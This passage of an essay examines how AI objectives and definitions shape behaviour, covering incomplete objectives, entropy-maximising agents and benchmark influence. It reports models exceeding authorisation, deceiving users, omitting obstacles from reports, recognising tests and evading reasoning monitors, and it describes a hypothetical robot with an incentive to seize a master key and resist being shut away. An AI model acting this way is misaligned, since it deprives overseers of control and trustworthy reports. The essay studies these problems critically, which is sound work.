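The damage in the toy case is limited because the third quality cannot fall below zero. Suppose instead that the machine can borrow from the third quality, and each borrowed unit reduces the true value by 1. If it borrows 88 units, it can put 50 into each of the other two qualities. Its score rises to 14.14, while the true value falls to −73.86. If borrowing were unlimited, the true value would fall without limit.

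### When the result does not hold

An incomplete objective can still leave people better off than they were. If all 12 units start in the third quality, the true value is only 3.46, so even a machine that leaves nothing in that quality raises the true value to 4.90. Technology can also increase the total available. With 20 units instead of 12, the machine would put 10 into each counted quality, for a true value of 6.32. That is higher than any split of 12 units could achieve, although an even split of 20 would be worth 7.75.

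The omission may also be unimportant. If the third quality counted for a tenth as much as the others, leaving it out would cause a loss of only about 0.01. Some qualities don't compete, so a developer who rewards only medical knowledge can get safer advice on doses as well. The model of incomplete objectives excludes such cases because it assumes that improving any quality leaves less room for the others.

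Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest ways to prevent the damage. One is for the machine to leave every unmentioned quality unchanged. Starting from 1, 1 and 10, it would then do no harm, but it would also do no good, because it couldn't change the 10. The designer would also need to protect a large and partly unknown set of qualities, which brings back the original problem of not knowing what to list.

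Alternatively, a person could keep revising the objective. From the same start, she tells the machine to increase the two scarcest qualities, watches, and stops it when all three reach 4. This works only if she can tell which qualities currently matter most, and if the machine moves slowly enough for her checks to keep up. The machine must also not waste resources. A wasteful machine might destroy a huge amount of the third quality for a tiny gain in the first, and the only safe response would be to switch it off before it did anything. Finally, it must not stop her from changing its objective, even if doing so might raise its score on the current one.

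The two methods work better together. If the person always names the scarcest and the most plentiful quality, and the machine leaves the third unchanged, the split goes from 1, 1, 10 to 5.5, 1, 5.5 and then to 3.25, 3.25, 5.5. The true value rises from 5.16 to 5.69 and then to 5.95, and it approaches 6 if she continues. She has to know what the current objective is missing, but never has to write down a complete one.

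### Keeping options open

Some researchers have tried to avoid listing qualities altogether. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed that intelligent behaviour could come from keeping as many futures open as possible. Their equation is:

F = T × ∇S(X, τ)

X is the present state of a system, and S is the entropy of the paths it could take during the next τ (tau) seconds. S is high when many different paths are about equally likely. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which S increases fastest, F is the force that pushes the system that way, and T sets how strong the force is.

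In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, a cart under this force swung a hanging pendulum upright and balanced it, because the pendulum can reach more positions from there. In another simulation, a disc used a second disc to free a third from a tube too narrow for the first to enter. The researchers had not programmed either result as a goal. The simulations therefore show that a very general rule can produce behaviour that looks purposeful, but not that intelligence in people or animals works this way.

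The aim is goal-neutral, because it counts futures without asking what they are good for. But it can reward taking control. Imagine a hotel robot that has keys to 8 rooms, and treat each room it could visit as one equally likely path. The entropy is then the logarithm of the number of rooms, which is 2.08. With the master key to all 200 rooms it would be 5.30, and locked in a cupboard it would be 0. The robot therefore has a reason to take the master key and to resist anyone who tries to shut it away. (If τ is five minutes and the key is ten minutes' walk away, it has no reason to bother.)

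This calculation leaves out the guests' privacy, so the robot has no reason to protect it. A designer could count the guests' options as well as the robot's, but the aim would then include a view about whose freedom matters.

An agent that tries only to keep its options open will also be bad at finishing tasks. A chess player who always chose the move that left the most possible continuations would avoid checkmating her opponent, because a finished game has none. Most agents value options as a means to something else, and at some point they have to give up some options to get it.

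### Machines that have to find out what we want

Russell instead calls machines beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve our objectives, and he wants them to learn those objectives from what people do. He rejects the standard model, in which a machine treats its instructions as complete. In his design, an instruction that mentions two qualities is evidence that both matter, but it doesn't rule out that others matter too.

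A machine of this kind has a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose a travel assistant finds a cheap flight that leaves at six in the morning. It assigns a 70% probability to its user liking the flight, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 30% probability to her hating it, which would be worth −20. Booking without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it asks, she can refuse a flight she hates, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7, minus the nuisance of the question. It should therefore ask unless the nuisance is greater than 6.

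The machine gains less by asking as it becomes more confident. At 99% it would gain only 0.2, so it would go ahead without asking if the question caused even a small annoyance. If its confidence is misplaced, it will go ahead when it should have asked. The calculation also assumes that the user knows what she wants and will say so.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's revised objectives work similarly, except that their model relies mostly on the person to notice what is missing. Under either approach, people can recover an omitted quality once they notice its absence. Losses that build up slowly or fall on people nobody consults are harder to recover.

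Russell's definition does not rank human goals, so most of the values come from the people the machine serves. A machine that served only its owner could help him cheat his neighbours. Russell wants machines to consider everyone's preferences, but then somebody has to choose a rule for weighing preferences that conflict. This moves the question of whose values decide from the machine's objective to that rule.

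### Whether definitions steer development

The choice of definition matters more if it affects what developers build, and the evidence that it does is strongest for benchmarks. According to Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, influential benchmarks shape research agendas and help determine which approaches become dominant. They cite the influence of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on the rise of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers).

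Researchers find it hard to stop using a benchmark like this, because they need scores on it to compare new work with old. No single researcher gains much by switching to a better test that nobody else uses. Researchers also improve the kind of model that does well on the benchmark, and they build software and train students around that kind of model. Other kinds then start at a disadvantage, partly because fewer people have worked on them.

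Benchmarks also help companies sell models. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called it the best model the foundation had tested. A company that expects to advertise a score has a reason to work on raising it beforehand.

However, developers also pursue revenue, whatever definition of intelligence they profess. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents two newer models as "a new standard for professional work" and emphasises costs and usage limits. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut Astra's standard prices by 20% and trained it to follow professionals' slide and spreadsheet templates. Customer demand seems a more likely reason for that training than any definition of intelligence.

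Customers can also protect a quality that a definition leaves out. One of the legal tests OpenAI cites gives zero on its main measure to any work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. Lawyers pay for accuracy because an invented citation can embarrass them in court. But customers have less reason to pay for qualities that benefit someone else. For example, a shopkeeper may never find out that his AI agent lies to suppliers, or may not mind.

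OpenAI is a poor test of whether a definition or the market has more influence, because its charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so its definition and its revenue both favour office tasks. Google is a better test. Several researchers at Google DeepMind worked on "Levels of AGI", which also counts things people value for non-economic reasons, but Google sells assistants for coding and office work much as OpenAI does. This suggests that the market has more influence than a published definition on the general kind of product a company sells. The definition may still influence research inside the company.

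Models usually improve on a benchmark after it appears, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because they also improve on tests that nobody is aiming at. A better experiment would be to build two equally hard tests of the same ability, publish one and keep the other secret for a few years. If scores rose much faster on the published test, the gap would be a fair estimate of that test's influence, although some of the gap might come from models memorising the questions.

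On present evidence, a definition probably has the most influence when someone turns it into a score that researchers compete on or a condition that a product must meet. A sentence in a company's charter influences what a model learns less directly.

### A model that OpenAI held back

A release condition can count against a model that might do well on capability tests, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people expected it to handle tasks without human help much better than GPT-6 Astra. A score that counts finished tasks would reward that ability, unless the scorer treated forbidden methods as failures, as METR usually does.

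On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. Jain also criticised how the model reported its work to users. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests, and tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back.

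Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. The trade-off is plausible. If a model finds that a folder it needs is locked, it can give up, ask for access or get around the lock. Training that only penalises giving up may encourage either of the other two, and getting around the lock is often quicker than asking. But a reward that distinguished asking from getting around the lock could make a model both persistent and well behaved.

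OpenAI had already built a test of this quality after the Hugging Face incident. It measures whether a model stays within its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without OpenAI's product safeguards, exceeded its limits in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The planned successor to GPT-6 Astra then failed to meet the bar on scope. OpenAI may have used other tests to decide that, but Astra's perfect result on this one did not guarantee that the next model would show the same restraint.

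The decision is some evidence against the view that developers simply follow revenue, since OpenAI gave up a planned launch of a stronger product. It is not conclusive, because businesses would be reluctant to buy an agent that misreports its work, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for earlier incidents. The delay was also fairly short, as OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement.

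The newer model met OpenAI's conditions for release but still had some related faults. According to OpenAI's report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". That resembles one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. A model can meet the minimum set by a release rule and still be worse in some respects than the one it replaces.

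A release rule also depends on how well the developer can detect violations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls the company's alignment tests proxies, because OpenAI can't put a model in every possible situation. The company also worries that models may recognise a test and behave differently. In one of its studies, models that scored better on a test also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores carry some information about real behaviour. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. A developer that selects models for passing an honesty test may end up selecting some that are good at recognising the test.

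Release conditions can also affect training. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds. It also tracks signs of misbehaviour during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before each new stage, and that the company's requirements slow down releases. A quality missing from the original objective can therefore still influence training if somebody checks for it and has the authority to stop the work.

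For now, that authority lies mostly with the developer. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. Another company, or the same one in a harder year, might accept a lower standard. A public regulator would also have to decide how often a model may exceed its permissions, but it would not lose a product launch by being strict.
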